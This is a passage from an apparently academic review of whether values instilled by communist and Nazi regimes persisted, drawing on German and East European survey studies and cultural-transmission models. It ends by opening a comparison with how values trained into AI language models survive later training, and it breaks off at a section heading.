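Labels such as "Stalinist" are a crude measure of indoctrination because they combine what schools taught with how much terror the state used. The dates of these periods may also not match what happened in schools. Pop-Eleches and Tucker date Polish Stalinism from 1946 to 1956, but the heavy Marxist-Leninist teaching in Polish schools lasted only from 1948 to 1954. A Polish child could therefore spend several "Stalinist" years in classrooms that were not especially doctrinaire.

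The four conditions that Neundorf and colleagues list for indoctrination in schools, including a coherent doctrine and time in the curriculum, would be a better guide. A researcher could score each country and year on these conditions, and separately on repression, to ask whether Stalinism had a weak lasting effect because its teaching failed or because its violence undid the teaching.

### Churches as competitors

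A church could give people a different account of the world from the one they heard in school. Pop-Eleches and Tucker expected Catholics and Protestants to resist communist teaching more than Orthodox Christians would. Orthodox churches had historically been more accommodating to rulers, while many credit the Catholic Church with helping Polish resistance. Research on Hungarian settlements had also found that Catholic and Protestant churches weakened the regime's influence.

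The table shows how much each year under communism lowered support for democracy and capitalism in the 2014 study, in points on each index.

| Religion | Democracy | Capitalism |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly no affiliation | −0.0043 | −0.0048 |
| Orthodox | −0.0049 | −0.0054 |
| Catholic | −0.0033 | −0.0024 |
| Protestant | −0.0026 | −0.0007 |

Over 30 years, the rates above amount to a fall in support for democracy of about 0.2 standard deviations among Orthodox respondents and 0.1 among Protestants, although the difference between the two groups passes only a one-sided significance test. There was almost no effect on Protestants' views of capitalism. The rates for democracy come from the article's regression table, because its text gives them as 0.050 and 0.026, which is ten times too large.

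Orthodox respondents were hardly more affected than people with no religion. This suggests that Catholic and Protestant communities protected their members and Orthodox communities had little effect either way, rather than that Orthodox believers were especially easy to persuade.

The apparent effect of religion may also partly reflect differences between countries. Most Orthodox respondents lived in countries such as Russia, Ukraine or Romania, while East Germany's Christians were largely Protestant. Among East Germans, years under communism did not reduce support for democracy, so some of the resistance attributed to Protestantism may instead reflect living in East Germany. The fixed effects remove differences in countries' average attitudes, but the model still assumes that, apart from religion, a year of communism had the same effect everywhere.

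The 2019 study found the same division in left-authoritarian views, with weaker effects among Catholics and Protestants than among Orthodox and Muslim respondents. It also found that the effect of exposure was about half as large among regular churchgoers as among people who rarely or never attended. The differences between denominations, however, were at least as large among people who stayed away as among churchgoers. If sermons had caused those differences, they should have been largest among churchgoers. Belonging to a Catholic or Protestant community, or growing up in one, seems to have mattered more than sermons.

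Church attendance is also hard to interpret because the surveys recorded it after communism had fallen. People who had always disliked the regime may have gone back to church in the 1990s, so their dislike would explain their churchgoing rather than the reverse. Pop-Eleches and Tucker acknowledge that current attendance is a noisy measure of what people did under communism.

### Villages, cities and the reach of the party

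Some people were harder for the party to reach. In the 2019 study, a year under communism had about a 40% larger effect on left-authoritarian views among city residents than among villagers. Pop-Eleches and Tucker had predicted this based on the political scientist Ken Jowitt's argument that communist parties had a much stronger presence in cities.

One test of this explanation compares countries where the state had taken over most farmland with Poland and five former Yugoslav republics, where it had not. A villager on a collective farm worked for the state, much like a factory worker, while a family with its own fields had less to do with the party. The gap between city and village in the effect of indoctrination was three times as large where farming had stayed mostly private. City dwellers were affected about equally in both groups of countries, so the regimes with private farms were less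 effective only in the countryside.

The surveys recorded where people lived when they answered. Many city dwellers had presumably grown up in villages, so the true gap between people raised in cities and people raised in villages may be larger than the measured one. Villagers' churchgoing did not explain the measured gap between city and village, which was similar among people who attended church and people who did not.

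Pop-Eleches and Tucker also found that the effect was about 15% larger among men than among women. They found no evidence that the gap arose because men were exposed to more propaganda in the army, the party or the workplace. Men who had been of conscription age under communism were no more affected than other men, and the gap was, if anything, clearer in countries where more women worked or joined the party. Women went to church more, which explained a little of the gap, since male and female churchgoers were affected about equally.

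### Backlash against the dictator's side

A regime may also turn people against its ideology. In *The ideological shadow of authoritarianism*, Dinas and Northmore-Ball used surveys of two million people in 50 countries to compare where people placed themselves on a left-right scale, with long-established democracies as the benchmark. People in former right-wing dictatorships, mostly in Latin America and Southern Europe, leaned further left than the benchmark. In former communist countries, people born after Stalin's era leaned further right.

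People might avoid the old regime's label for three reasons. The rewards and pressures that produced support disappear with the regime. People who hid their dislike can now express it. New politicians also have an interest in condemning the past, which makes support for the old side embarrassing. Researchers in Brazil have described an "ashamed right", politicians who place themselves to the left of their actual positions.

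Stalinism may have had opposing effects, since repression strengthened the bias against the left and indoctrination weakened it. Older East Europeans leaned left even though they had lived through the worst repression. Either the indoctrination of those years outweighed the terror, or the later decades of communism did more to shape their views.

People who avoid a label may also still accept parts of the doctrine. A Pole who would never call herself left-wing may still want the state to guarantee her pension. Voters' feelings about parties suggest that the backlash was weaker after communism than after right-wing rule. In former right-wing dictatorships, opponents of right-wing parties disliked them more than ordinary disagreement would explain. In Eastern Europe, opponents of the communist parties' successors disliked them no more than other parties they opposed.

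### What people had gained under the regime

A dictatorship's performance could also determine whether it left supporters or opponents. The 2023 version of *Alternative Legacies of Authoritarianism* presents evidence that, after the transition, people hold positions close to the dictator's in countries where the economy had grown quickly under the dictatorship and the ruling party was not violently ousted.

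Pop-Eleches and Tucker, crediting an anonymous reviewer, similarly suggest that people in already developed countries might have judged communism more critically than people in countries where it brought obvious improvements. They also suggest that strong political identities from before communism could have weakened indoctrination, much as old prejudice strengthened it in Germany. They did not test either idea in that study.

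Czechs whose towns had factories and secondary schools long before 1948 had less reason to credit the party with improving their lives than villagers elsewhere whose parents could not read. If those villagers later defend the old system, their parents' lives may have shaped that view as much as anything they learned in civics class.

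## Did the values fade after the regime fell?

A gap between two populations can close because people change their minds or because younger people with other views replace them. If 60% of East Germans and 40% of West Germans want the state to provide for people, and 30 years later both figures are 40%, the East Germans who held that view may have changed their minds or died. Researchers can tell the difference only by tracking each generation separately or, better, by interviewing the same people again.

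### The first sixteen years

The German Socio-Economic Panel first asked about state provision in 1997. The International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions in many countries, had already asked East and West Germans in 1990 what the government should be responsible for, and asked again in 1996 and 2006. The table shows the share who answered "definitely", with the East-West gap in percentage points in the last three columns.

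| The government should definitely provide or do this | East, 1990 and 2006 | West, 1990 and 2006 | Gap 1990 | Gap 1996 | Gap 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decent living standard for the old | 85%, 54% | 54%, 45% | 31 | 17 | 9 |
| A decent living standard for the unemployed | 52%, 26% | 19%, 15% | 33 | 21 | 11 |
| Health care for the sick | 82%, 62% | 57%, 51% | 25 | 15 | 11 |
| A job for everyone who wants one | 63%, 46% | 30%, 30% | 33 | 29 | 16 |
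| Decent housing for those who can't afford it | 49%, 25% | 24%, 21% | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Smaller income differences | 48%, 50% | 22%, 26% | 26 | 23 | 24 |

On most questions the gap between East and West Germans fell by more than half, mainly because East Germans changed their answers. The exception was income differences, about which East Germans were as egalitarian in 2006 as in 1990.

The 1990 figures also show that the hardship of the 1990s can't have created the gap in the panel's 1997 data. The gap already existed in 1990, before most of the factory closures, and it was wider then than in 1996. Hardship may still have slowed its narrowing.

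*Policy feedback, generational replacement, and attitudes to state intervention* (2010), by the sociologist Stefan Svallfors, used these surveys to compare generations. On an index of support for government action, East Germans born before 1950 scored 17 points above West Germans of the same age in 1990 and 11 points above them in 2006. For people born between 1950 and 1974, the gap fell from 13 points to 9 over the same period. For people born from 1975 onwards, it was about 2 points in 2006.

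Within each of the two older generations, about a third of the gap disappeared in 16 years. This must be mostly because people changed their minds. The youngest generation had almost no gap, so the overall difference would shrink further as it replaced the older ones. Svallfors regards this replacement as a key way that new institutions change attitudes.

### The slowdown after 2002

Convergence appears slower in the German Socio-Economic Panel. The gap was 15 to 18 points in 1997 and had narrowed by 3.6 to 6.5 points by 2002. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, who had only those two survey rounds, calculated that the gap would close in 20 to 40 years if it kept narrowing at the same rate.

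When the panel repeated the questions in 2017, the gap had not kept narrowing at that speed. The table gives the share of the 1997 gap that remained in each later round, calculated from the coefficients of a model that adjusts for age, education, work and income. The "everyone" columns draw on about 24,800 people born before 1989, and the "same people" columns cover only the 2,327 who answered in all three rounds.

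| Financial security for | Everyone, 2002 | Everyone, 2017 | Same people, 2002 | Same people, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unemployed | 69% | 24% | 65% | 62% |
| The sick | 63% | 55% | 65% | 59% |
| Families | 77% | 72% | 94% | 92% |
| The old | 64% | 58% | 90% | 113% |
| People needing care | 57% | 57% | 48% | 46% |

Among people who answered every time, almost all the narrowing happened before 2002. Over the next 15 years, their gap did not change significantly on any question, though for the old it grew slightly.

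Between 2002 and 2017, the gap on support for the unemployed fell by a further 6.8 points across the whole population, but by only 0.5 among the same people followed over that period. Most of the narrowing must therefore have come from younger people replacing older ones in the sample. People with particular views might also have dropped out of the panel, but respondents' earlier answers did not consistently predict who left.

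On the other four questions, replacement also did little to narrow the gap over 15 years. The gap barely changed, either among everyone or among the same people. It would be fair to say that replacement accounts for most of the later narrowing, but that narrowing was small.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. The panel did not cover 1990 to 1996, when views changed fastest in the other survey, which ended in 2006. Together they suggest that many East Germans revised their views in the first decade or so after reunification, and that the remaining difference then stayed roughly the same.

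### Who moved towards whom

The gap between East and West Germans can narrow because West Germans change their views, not only because East Germans give up what they believed under communism. Between 1997 and 2017, the share who wanted the state to provide for the unemployed rose from about 63% to about 69% in the West and fell from 79% to 74% in the East, so roughly half of the narrowing came from the West. On security for families, the eastern share hardly changed, going from 49% to 48%, while the western share rose by about two points.

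Once the model allows for age and circumstances, the East Germans who answered in all three rounds were at least as pro-state in 2017 as in 1997 on four of the five questions, and about the same on support for the unemployed. Their gap with West Germans narrowed because West Germans moved towards the state even faster. The size of these changes depends on how the model separates the effects of ageing from changes over time that affected everyone. But the raw shares show a similar pattern, so it would be misleading to say the preference wore off.

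Unemployment after reunification also affected the gap, since people in states with higher unemployment were more pro-state. After adjusting for state unemployment rates, the East-West gap was wider in 2017 than in 2002 on four of the five questions. Presumably some of the apparent convergence was due to the eastern economy's recovery.

The eastern states also diverged from one another. By 2017, people in Thuringia differed from West Germans by about three points or less on four questions, and they were less pro-state than West Germans on support for the unemployed. In Brandenburg, about three-quarters or more of the 1997 gap remained on every question. The two states had the same schools, ruling party and planned economy until 1990, so their differences in 2017 probably arose later, although each state's sample is small.

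In 2018 the panel asked East Germans about their lives before reunification. About a fifth had belonged to the ruling party or worked in sensitive public-sector jobs, and can be counted as supporters of the regime. Another fifth had joined the demonstrations or opposition movements of 1989 and 1990. In 1997 the supporters were generally the most pro-state, and their views took longer to approach those of West Germans. But the opponents also wanted significantly more from the state than West Germans did on four of the five questions.

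People gave these accounts of themselves almost 30 years later, and they may remember being braver than they were. If the accounts are roughly right, people could absorb the expectation that the state would look after them without believing in the regime. That would make habit a better explanation for the preference than doctrine.

### When will the gap close?

If the gaps kept narrowing at their 2002–2017 pace, the one on support for the unemployed would have closed by 2025. Counting from 2017, the gap would take 98 years to close on support for the sick, 144 years for the old and 208 years for people needing care.

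The arithmetic for the sick is simple. The gap was 9.8 points in 2017 and had fallen by 1.5 points in 15 years, or 0.1 points a year, so

years to close = 9.8 ÷ 0.1 = 98

This estimate is unreliable because the 1.5-point fall is too small to distinguish from no change, in which case the gap would never close. A 3-point fall would look much the same in the survey but would give an estimate of 49 years. Dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large result that small errors can change greatly.

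The same method would also have failed in the other direction. On the newer figures, the gap for the sick fell by about 6.5 points between 1997 and 2002, to 11.3 points. A forecaster who extended that trend in 2002 would have expected the gap to vanish by about 2011.

The straight-line estimate also leaves out differences between generations. When the model treats each generation separately, the 2017 gap on the sick, the old and people needing care is about 17 to 22 points among those born before 1946 but only 2 to 5 points among those born after 1975. The older group was already over 70, and as its members die, the overall gap should shrink considerably within a few decades, even if nobody changes their mind. This forecast is uncertain, because the model assumes that the gap narrowed by the same amount in every generation, and Germans born after 1990 to East German parents still seem to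 lean towards the state, but 208 years is far longer than the evidence justifies.

### Solidarity without convergence

The slowest convergence appears in research on behaviour. In the solidarity game, players in a laboratory say how much of a 10-mark prize they would give to anonymous losers if they won. When economics students played it about five years after reunification, East Germans offered roughly half as much as West Germans and expected much less from others, according to Ariely, Garcia and colleagues in *The True Legacy of Two Really Existing Economic Systems*.

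In *Still different after all these years*, Brosig-Koch, Helbach and colleagues (2011) found that the difference in social behaviour between East and West Germans had not narrowed 20 years after reunification. The paper's 2010 version dates the two sets of experiments to 1995 and 2009. They conclude that social behaviour changes more slowly than political values, and suggest this is because people do better when they act as they expect others to act. A student who expects nothing from strangers has less reason to give, and a whole group can stay stuck in that expectation.

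This result does not contradict the surveys, which measured something different. The second group of students were mostly small children when the Wall fell, so they must have picked up their behaviour from the people around them rather than kept a value they had learned as adults under communism. It is also not an indoctrination effect in the ordinary sense, because the regime preached solidarity and these East Germans showed less of it. People who expect the state to help losers may feel less need to do so themselves, but the experiments did not test that.

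### What recent surveys add

In the tenth round of the European Social Survey, Germans who had grown up under socialism were more committed than others to a socialist idea of democracy, and also to a populist one. But young people's ideas of democracy in East and West were converging. This suggests that, as in the earlier surveys, the difference is mostly among people who remember the old system.

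In 2026 Wurthmann reported how Germans judged a possible coalition between the Christian Democrats and The Left, the party descended from East Germany's ruling party. People who came of age while East Germany existed rejected the coalition most strongly, and those who came of age after reunification were less negative. This is a weak test of communist teaching because the older group is defined by period and would include West Germans who grew up fearing the East. People living in eastern Germany also viewed the coalition less negatively. Still, Wurthmann expects that the division may gradually soften as younger generations replace older ones.

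### An attempt to undo Nazi teaching

Where East Germans' views changed, they did so without any programme aimed at each individual's beliefs. After 1945, by contrast, the Allies set out to remove Nazis from public life and re-educate the population. Each occupying power did this differently in its own zone. In a 2012 working paper, Voigtländer and Voth used these differences to study whether denazification reduced antisemitism in the long run.

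The American denazification programme was the most ambitious and affected about a quarter of the zone's population. The authorities dismissed many officials and made many Germans visit concentration camps or watch films about them. But they dealt with minor cases first, so small offenders often received harsh penalties while important Nazis escaped punishment. By 1948 more than 80% of the dismissed civil servants were back in their jobs. In the Bavarian district of Wolfratshausen, where a fifth of the inhabitants had been party members, the head of the district and his associate stamped every questionnaire to say they knew of nothing against the person. Support for denazification among Germans in the American zone fell from 57% in 1946 to 17% in 1949.

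The British concentrated on powerful Nazis and limited dismissals, and many Germans in their zone wanted them to be stricter. The Soviets thoroughly removed high-ranking officials, especially judges, but encouraged ordinary Nazi Party members to join the communists.

Voigtländer and Voth used the 1996 and 2006 national surveys to compare people living in the four former zones. The second column gives the difference from the American zone on the seven-point broad measure of antisemitism, adjusted for age, education, town size and the share of foreigners.

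| Former zone | Committed antisemites | Broad measure, compared with the American zone |
|---|---|---|
| American | 6.7% | |
| British | 3.9% | −0.35 |
| French | 7.6% | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Soviet | 3.0% | −0.33 |

The British zone's advantage of 0.35 points is as large as the extra hostility of the generation born in the 1930s. This advantage could reflect older regional differences, since antisemitic parties and the early Nazi party had been weaker in what became the British zone. Voigtländer and Voth therefore controlled for past votes, and also ran a comparison limited to towns within 100 kilometres of the border between the British and American zones.

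They describe the results as nearly identical, which is true when they control for Nazi votes. The effect is weakest when they control for votes for antisemitic parties before 1914, the check that goes back furthest. The British advantage on the broad measure then shrinks to 0.24, and near the border it falls to 0.13 and could be due to chance. For committed antisemitism, the advantage is no longer significant. These versions leave out towns where no antisemitic party had stood, so the smaller and different sample may be partly responsible.

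There are other reasons for caution about the effect of occupation policy. Middle Franconia had the lowest average antisemitism of any prefecture in the surveys and Lower Bavaria the highest, yet both were in the American zone, so the occupiers' policy cannot have been the main influence on either. The working paper does not describe French policy in any detail, and few of its towns were in the French zone. The Soviet zone then had 40 years of communist rule, and Voigtländer and Voth acknowledge that this makes the effect of the occupation itself hard to identify. By the time of the surveys, people had also had half a century to move.

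The comparison covers respondents of all ages, so it doesn't show whether denazification changed the minds of the children the Nazis had taught. Those children were too young for questionnaires and tribunals, and would have met the policy mainly through new textbooks and their parents' resentment or acceptance of it. The published 2015 article concentrates on the effects of Nazi teaching. The argument about the zones rests on the working paper and its authors' summary for general readers.

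Voth and Voigtländer (2012) conclude in *Hatred transformed* that policies designed to change Germans' views largely failed after 1945, and that mild measures with public support may work best. The first conclusion seems sound, since the share of Germans whom surveys classed as antisemites fell only slightly between 1946 and the 1970s. The second is a reasonable guess based on one comparison of two occupation zones.

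### Living under a democracy

Ordinary life under a new system may do more to change minds than a campaign does. In *On the endogeneity of political preferences*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2015) analysed 380,000 survey answers from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013. They found that, among people in the same country and year, those who had lived under democracy longer supported it more. About 8.5 more years under democracy was associated with the same increase in support as having secondary rather than only primary education.

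Comparing people within one country still makes it hard to separate the effect of years under democracy from the effect of age. In a country that has always been democratic, a person's years under democracy equal their age. In a country that became democratic in 1990 and stayed so, everyone who was alive then has had the same number of years. The useful information comes mainly from countries that changed system more than once, where an older person may have lived under an earlier democracy that a younger person missed. A country's democratic history before a person's birth does not seem to affect that person's support for democracy, which is evidence against a purely national explanation.

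In Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time*, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln says the effect is general, so people also get used to autocracies. On this view, the same process builds support for a dictatorship while people live under it and wears that support down afterward.

In Pop-Eleches and Tucker's 2014 study, 30 more years of communism lowered support for democracy by about as much as secondary education raised it. If 8.5 years of democracy raised support by that much, most of the difference should have disappeared by the end of the 1990s. Instead, distrust of democracy at first grew among people with long exposure to communism. The two estimates come from different surveys and rest on different assumptions about age, so they need not match exactly. But a year of democracy in Russia in 1993, when prices were out of control and people had lost their savings, probably did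 less to increase support for democracy than a year in West Germany in 1960.

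## Do children born after the regime fell inherit its values?

The death of older generations closes a gap between two populations only if younger people think differently from their elders. Germans born in the 1990s never joined the Pioneers or took an East German civics class, but many of their parents did and may have passed on what they learned. Similarly, West Germans born in the 1960s could have picked up antisemitism from parents who attended Nazi schools.

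### How a trait passes down

*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) sets out the standard model of how values pass from one generation to the next, building on earlier work in biology and anthropology. Everyone in the model has one of two traits, such as wanting or not wanting the state to provide for people. Each family has one parent and one child. The parent passes on their own trait with probability τ (vertical transmission). If this fails, the child copies someone chosen at random from the population, perhaps a teacher or a neighbour (oblique transmission).

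If a share q of the population has the trait, the person whom the child copies has it with probability q. The chance that a child keeps a parent's trait is therefore

τ + (1 − τ)q

With τ = 0.4 and q = 0.3, a child whose parent has the trait acquires it with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. A child whose parent lacks the trait can still acquire it from someone else, with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.40, which is τ. Many children who share their parents' views would therefore have held them even if their parents had not.

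Suppose there are 100 families with one child each, and the parents in 30 of them have the trait. On average, 17.4 of those 30 children keep the trait and 12.6 of the other 70 acquire it, so the total is still 30. This is true for any value of τ, as long as it is the same in all families. Even if parents had no direct influence and every child copied a stranger, the share would stay at 30%.

A trait can therefore fade only if some families pass on their views less successfully than others, or if something outside the model, such as a school system, pushes children in one direction. If τₐ is the probability for families with the trait and τ_b the probability for the rest, the share changes in each generation by

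q(1 − q)(τₐ − τ_b)

The table shows the trait over three generations in three cases. The third case extends the model by assuming that a quarter of the children who do not take their trait directly from their parent learn the opposite view at school.

| Case | Parents | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All families equally successful (τ = 0.4) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
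| Families with the trait half as successful (0.2 against 0.4) | 30% | 26% | 22% | 19% |
| Equally successful, but schools teach the opposite | 30% | 26% | 22% | 18% |

The last two rows are almost identical, so we cannot tell from a falling share whether parents gave up or schools intervened. Parents' influence matters in the third case because it protects children from the school. If τ were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the share would fall only to 28.5% in the first generation.

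### Do parents try harder when few people agree with them?

In the full model, parents judge their children's choices by their own preferences, so they want their children to share their trait and choose how much effort to put into passing it on. Parents whose view is widespread can rely on other people to teach it to their children, while parents in a minority have to do more at home. Bisin and Verdier call this cultural substitution and show that it prevents either trait from disappearing.

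Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, give a simple version, in which a family's probability of success is

τ = (1 − share of people with the parent's trait) × V

where V measures how much the parent would mind if the child had the other trait. Suppose that V is 0.2 for parents who keep a fallen regime's doctrine and 0.6 for those who reject it. If 30% of parents hold the doctrine, their τ is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the other parents' τ is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the doctrine loses ground. At 25%, both probabilities equal 0.15 and the decline stops. A doctrine could thus survive indefinitely as a minority view, even though its supporters care less about passing it on than its opponents do about preventing it.

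This prediction depends on how much parents mind their children holding different views, which the studies of former dictatorships have not measured. An East German mother might not care whether her son prefers a private pension. A West German father with antisemitic views in 1960 might have wanted his children to share them but kept quiet because repeating them could get the children into trouble. In both cases V would be small. Some children may also be more willing to copy a popular view than a rare one, which would push the population towards agreement. *Economic Models of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2025) still treats the original model as the framework that newer ones extend.

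### A constant share and a shrinking gap

The model has a different implication for the gap between East and West Germans. Suppose that 50% of East German parents and 35% of West German parents want the state to provide, and that all families have a τ of 0.4. If their children grow up in one mixed society and copy anyone in it, the gap in the next generation is

0.4 × 15 points = 6 points

and in the generation after that 2.4 points. The share of all Germans who want the state to provide does not change. The view has simply spread evenly across the two groups of families.

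If the children copy only people from their own region, the gap stays at 15 points forever. The real outcome must lie between the two cases, because most children of East Germans grew up in the East but also watch national television, and many move. How long a regime's legacy separates two groups therefore depends on how much the groups mix as well as on what parents teach.

### Germans born in the 1990s

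The German Socio-Economic Panel allows a direct test because it links young adults to their parents. In 2017 it put its five questions on state provision to about 870 people born between 1990 and 1999. A statistical model compared those who had at least one parent from East Germany with those who had none, and separately compared people born in the eastern and western states. A second model also accounted for whether at least one parent had given a pro-state answer in the same survey, which was known for about 845 people.

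The table gives each difference in percentage points. These are rough conversions from the coefficients of a probit model.

| Financial security for | East German parent | Born in an eastern state | Pro-state parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unemployed | +5 | −4 | +17 |
| The sick | +2 | +3 | +8 |
| Families | +15 | −5 | +16 |
| The old | +14 | +2 | +11 |
| People needing care | +5 | +1 | +9 |

Young people with an East German parent were more pro-state on all five questions, but only the result on families is statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the result on old age just misses it. Being born in the East made no clear difference. Taken at face value, this means that young people got the preference from their parents rather than their surroundings.

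The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. Most people born in the eastern states in the 1990s had East German parents, so the comparison depends on the smaller number born in one part of Germany to parents from the other, such as children born in Munich to a couple from Leipzig. Each figure in the first two columns has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so place could still have a sizeable effect.

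Adding the first two columns gives the gap between typical young East and West Germans, which ranges from 1 point on state provision for the unemployed to 16 points on provision for the old. Svallfors, using a different survey, found almost no gap in 2006 among Germans born from 1975 onwards. The panel's results are therefore evidence that some preference for state provision survived into this generation, but they are too imprecise to show how much.

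### Did the parents' opinions make the difference?

The third column shows the firmest result. Young people with a pro-state parent were more likely to be pro-state themselves on every question, and all five differences are statistically significant. This was true in both East and West, and mothers' and fathers' views mattered about equally.

In the simple model, τ is the difference between children whose parents have a trait and children whose parents lack it. Based on the third column, τ would be only about 0.08 to 0.17. That is probably too low, because one survey answer is a noisy measure of a parent's views, and noise weakens the apparent link. Some children also had one parent who favoured the state and one who did not.

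But even a much higher τ could not explain the first column. On the questions about families and old people, East and West Germans born before 1989 differed by about 10 to 12 points in 2017. If parents pass on their views with a probability below one, the gap between their children should be smaller than that when the children grew up in the same surroundings, but the estimates are 14 and 15 points. When the second model took parents' answers into account, the effect of having an East German parent fell slightly on four of the five questions, but it remained clear or borderline on the two about families and old people.

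Chance is the simplest explanation for the excess, given the margins of error. Family finances could also explain it, because the models adjusted for age, sex and whether a person was working, but not for the family's income or wealth. A 22-year-old whose parents lost their jobs in the 1990s and have no savings can expect less help from them, so she has good reason to want the state to provide for families and the old, even if she didn't learn that view from her parents.

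The parents' and children's answers also come from the same year, so a daughter who has just looked after a sick relative may have changed her father's views, or the experience may have changed both of theirs. The panel asked many parents the same questions in 1997, when their children were seven at most. Using those answers would rule out any influence from the children.

### Towns with many extremists born in the 1930s

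Voigtländer and Voth looked for inheritance across towns instead of within families. Towns with an unusually large share of committed antisemites among people born in the 1930s also had markedly more antisemitism among people born after 1945, 1955, 1965 and even 1975. The link remained after they controlled for earlier antisemitism in each town, which had made Nazi teaching more effective and could have produced the same pattern. They call it an "echo effect" of the indoctrination of the 1930s.

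The four results are not fully independent, because each group contains the next. People born after 1975 are in all four groups. Their result is the most interesting, since they started school after 1980, when the 1930s generation was in its forties and early fifties. Many of them would have met that generation as teachers, employers or neighbours rather than as parents.

The measure of local extremism is crude because a typical town's figure rests on three or four people born in the 1930s. Such random error is more likely to hide a link than to create one, so the true link may be stronger than the measured one. But errors that affect both generations in a town could create a false link. For example, both would give more hostile answers if a single interviewer questioned most people in the town and made them feel free to speak, or if a local dispute had stirred up hostility in the year of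 the survey.

The votes before 1914 are also an imperfect control for earlier prejudice. A local tradition they missed could have influenced children in the 1930s and again in the 1970s, without Nazi schooling affecting the later group. In their working paper, Voigtländer and Voth report that old votes predict present-day antisemitism about as well among people born after 1950 as among those born around 1910, which suggests that a local tradition can last that long. But in the article's model, which separates the 1930s generation from everyone else, there is almost no link outside that generation, so the evidence that such traditions last is mixed.

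### Most children did not inherit it

Differences between towns can persist across generations even when antisemitism falls steeply in the country as a whole. About 10% of Germans born in the 1930s were committed antisemites, compared with about 3% of those born after 1950. In the basic model, where all families are equally successful at passing on their views, the share would not have fallen.

People born between about 1955 and 1970 mostly had parents born between 1925 and 1945, a group that includes the 1930s generation and some less antisemitic people born just before or after it. Suppose 6% of these parents were committed antisemites, and 3% of all these parents' children were too. If every antisemitic child had learned the view from a parent, at most half of the antisemitic parents would have passed it on. Some children learned it elsewhere, so the true proportion must have been lower.

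This calculation assumes that both generations answered equally frankly, and it applies only to extreme views. A child could reject the claim that Jews share the blame for their own persecution and still feel uneasy about a Jewish neighbour. Still, the fall is probably too large for unequal frankness alone to explain. Something outside the family changed many children's views. Post-war textbooks and the taboo on open antisemitism are plausible causes, but the parents' silence would have had the same effect.

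Evidence from outside Germany also suggests that some communist attitudes pass down more readily than others. In Pop-Eleches and Tucker's surveys, the youngest generations shared their elders' support for state welfare but not their mix of left-wing and anti-democratic views. This may be because children heard their parents defend the old pension system more often than one-party rule.

### Separating family from place

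Parents and children usually live in the same town, go to the same kind of school and face the same job market. When they share a value, the child may have picked it up from these surroundings rather than from the parents. To separate the two influences, researchers need people whose parents' values differed from those common where they grew up.

In their working paper, Voigtländer and Voth used seven survey questions to measure hostility to foreigners, and compared immigrants with Germans living in the same town. The views of 323 first-generation immigrants were not significantly linked to those of their German neighbours. But immigrants' children who had grown up in Germany were more hostile to foreigners where their German neighbours were more hostile, and this link was stronger among older ones, who had spent more years in the country.

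Second-generation immigrants are unlikely to have learned the local hostility to foreigners at home, since first-generation immigrants did not share it. Local economic conditions are also a poor explanation, because first-generation immigrants faced the same shortage of jobs or flats in the same towns. The remaining explanation is that the second generation learned it from people around them, especially at school. But the comparison does not separate the influence of teachers from that of classmates, and the first-generation immigrants in the survey were not necessarily the parents of the second-generation ones. Hostility to foreigners also differs from antisemitism, though the antisemitism of earlier decades survived better in towns where immigrants' children had taken on local views.

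The children of East Germans who moved west after 1990 provide the opposite comparison, because they had East German parents but grew up in the West. The results for Germans born in the 1990s rest partly on such families. But the movers were generally less pro-state than those who stayed, so data on their children may understate what families pass on.

Population movements can also test the influence of place. After 1945, the authorities allocated millions of refugees from the East to towns according to how much housing was still standing. Voigtländer and Voth found that pre-war voting predicted modern antisemitism less well in places that had taken in many refugees. This suggests that old attitudes depended on the people who held them, since newcomers should have made less difference if something permanent about a town had produced those attitudes.

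None of these comparisons isolates the effect of schooling, as the Chinese textbook study did. Researchers could use a similar school reform to test whether changing lessons also changed the views of the pupils' children, who would be the first generation to receive the doctrine only second-hand. The Polish reform of 1954 is old enough for this, since the children of the pupils it affected are now middle-aged.

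### What families agree on

In the 1996 German survey, about 75% of people said their family generally agreed about foreigners, and 69% said their friends did. In the working paper, the antisemitic votes of earlier generations clearly predicted people's views of Jews among those whose families agreed, but hardly predicted them at all among the rest. The pattern for friends was similar.

This fits the model if a child who hears only one view at home is more likely to adopt it, so that τ is higher in families that agree. But the question was about foreigners, not Jews, and the group without agreement was small. Voigtländer and Voth also point out that the causation could run the other way, because a strong local tradition would produce families and friends who agree.

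Studies of families have found similar results. Avdeenko and Siedler found in 2017 that German parents pass on support for the far right to their children. In research from 1999 that the working paper cites, right-wing Germans reported twice as many grandparents who had belonged to the Nazi Party or the SS as other Germans did. The true difference may be smaller, because people on the far right may be more willing to mention a grandfather in the SS, and families that regret such a past may never have told their grandchildren.

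Families also pass on opposition to a regime. The same research found that young East Germans were more critical of the old regime if their parents had opposed it, and that how strongly they inherited their parents' views depended on how well parent and child got along.

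## Do values trained into an AI model early survive later training?

Researchers can choose what an AI model learns early in training, train the same model again without those lessons, and question it after each stage of training. Those who study former dictatorships cannot choose what a child learned or raise the same child again without the lessons.

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a body of text that often contains hundreds of billions of tokens. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, usually by training it on sample conversations and then adjusting it towards the answers that people or other models prefer. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller dataset, including training by a customer after the model's release. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and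 colleagues, 2026), a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, but developers typically add the assistant's identity and values only in post-training.

### A test of depth

A trained disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as declining dangerous requests or praising a government. It is deep if later training against it fails or works only briefly.

This definition requires the disposition to survive training against it. Further training on mathematics is an easier test, because nothing in the mathematics rewards the opposite behaviour, and training in the same direction is hardly a test at all. Few experiments include training against the disposition.

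### Lessons during pretraining

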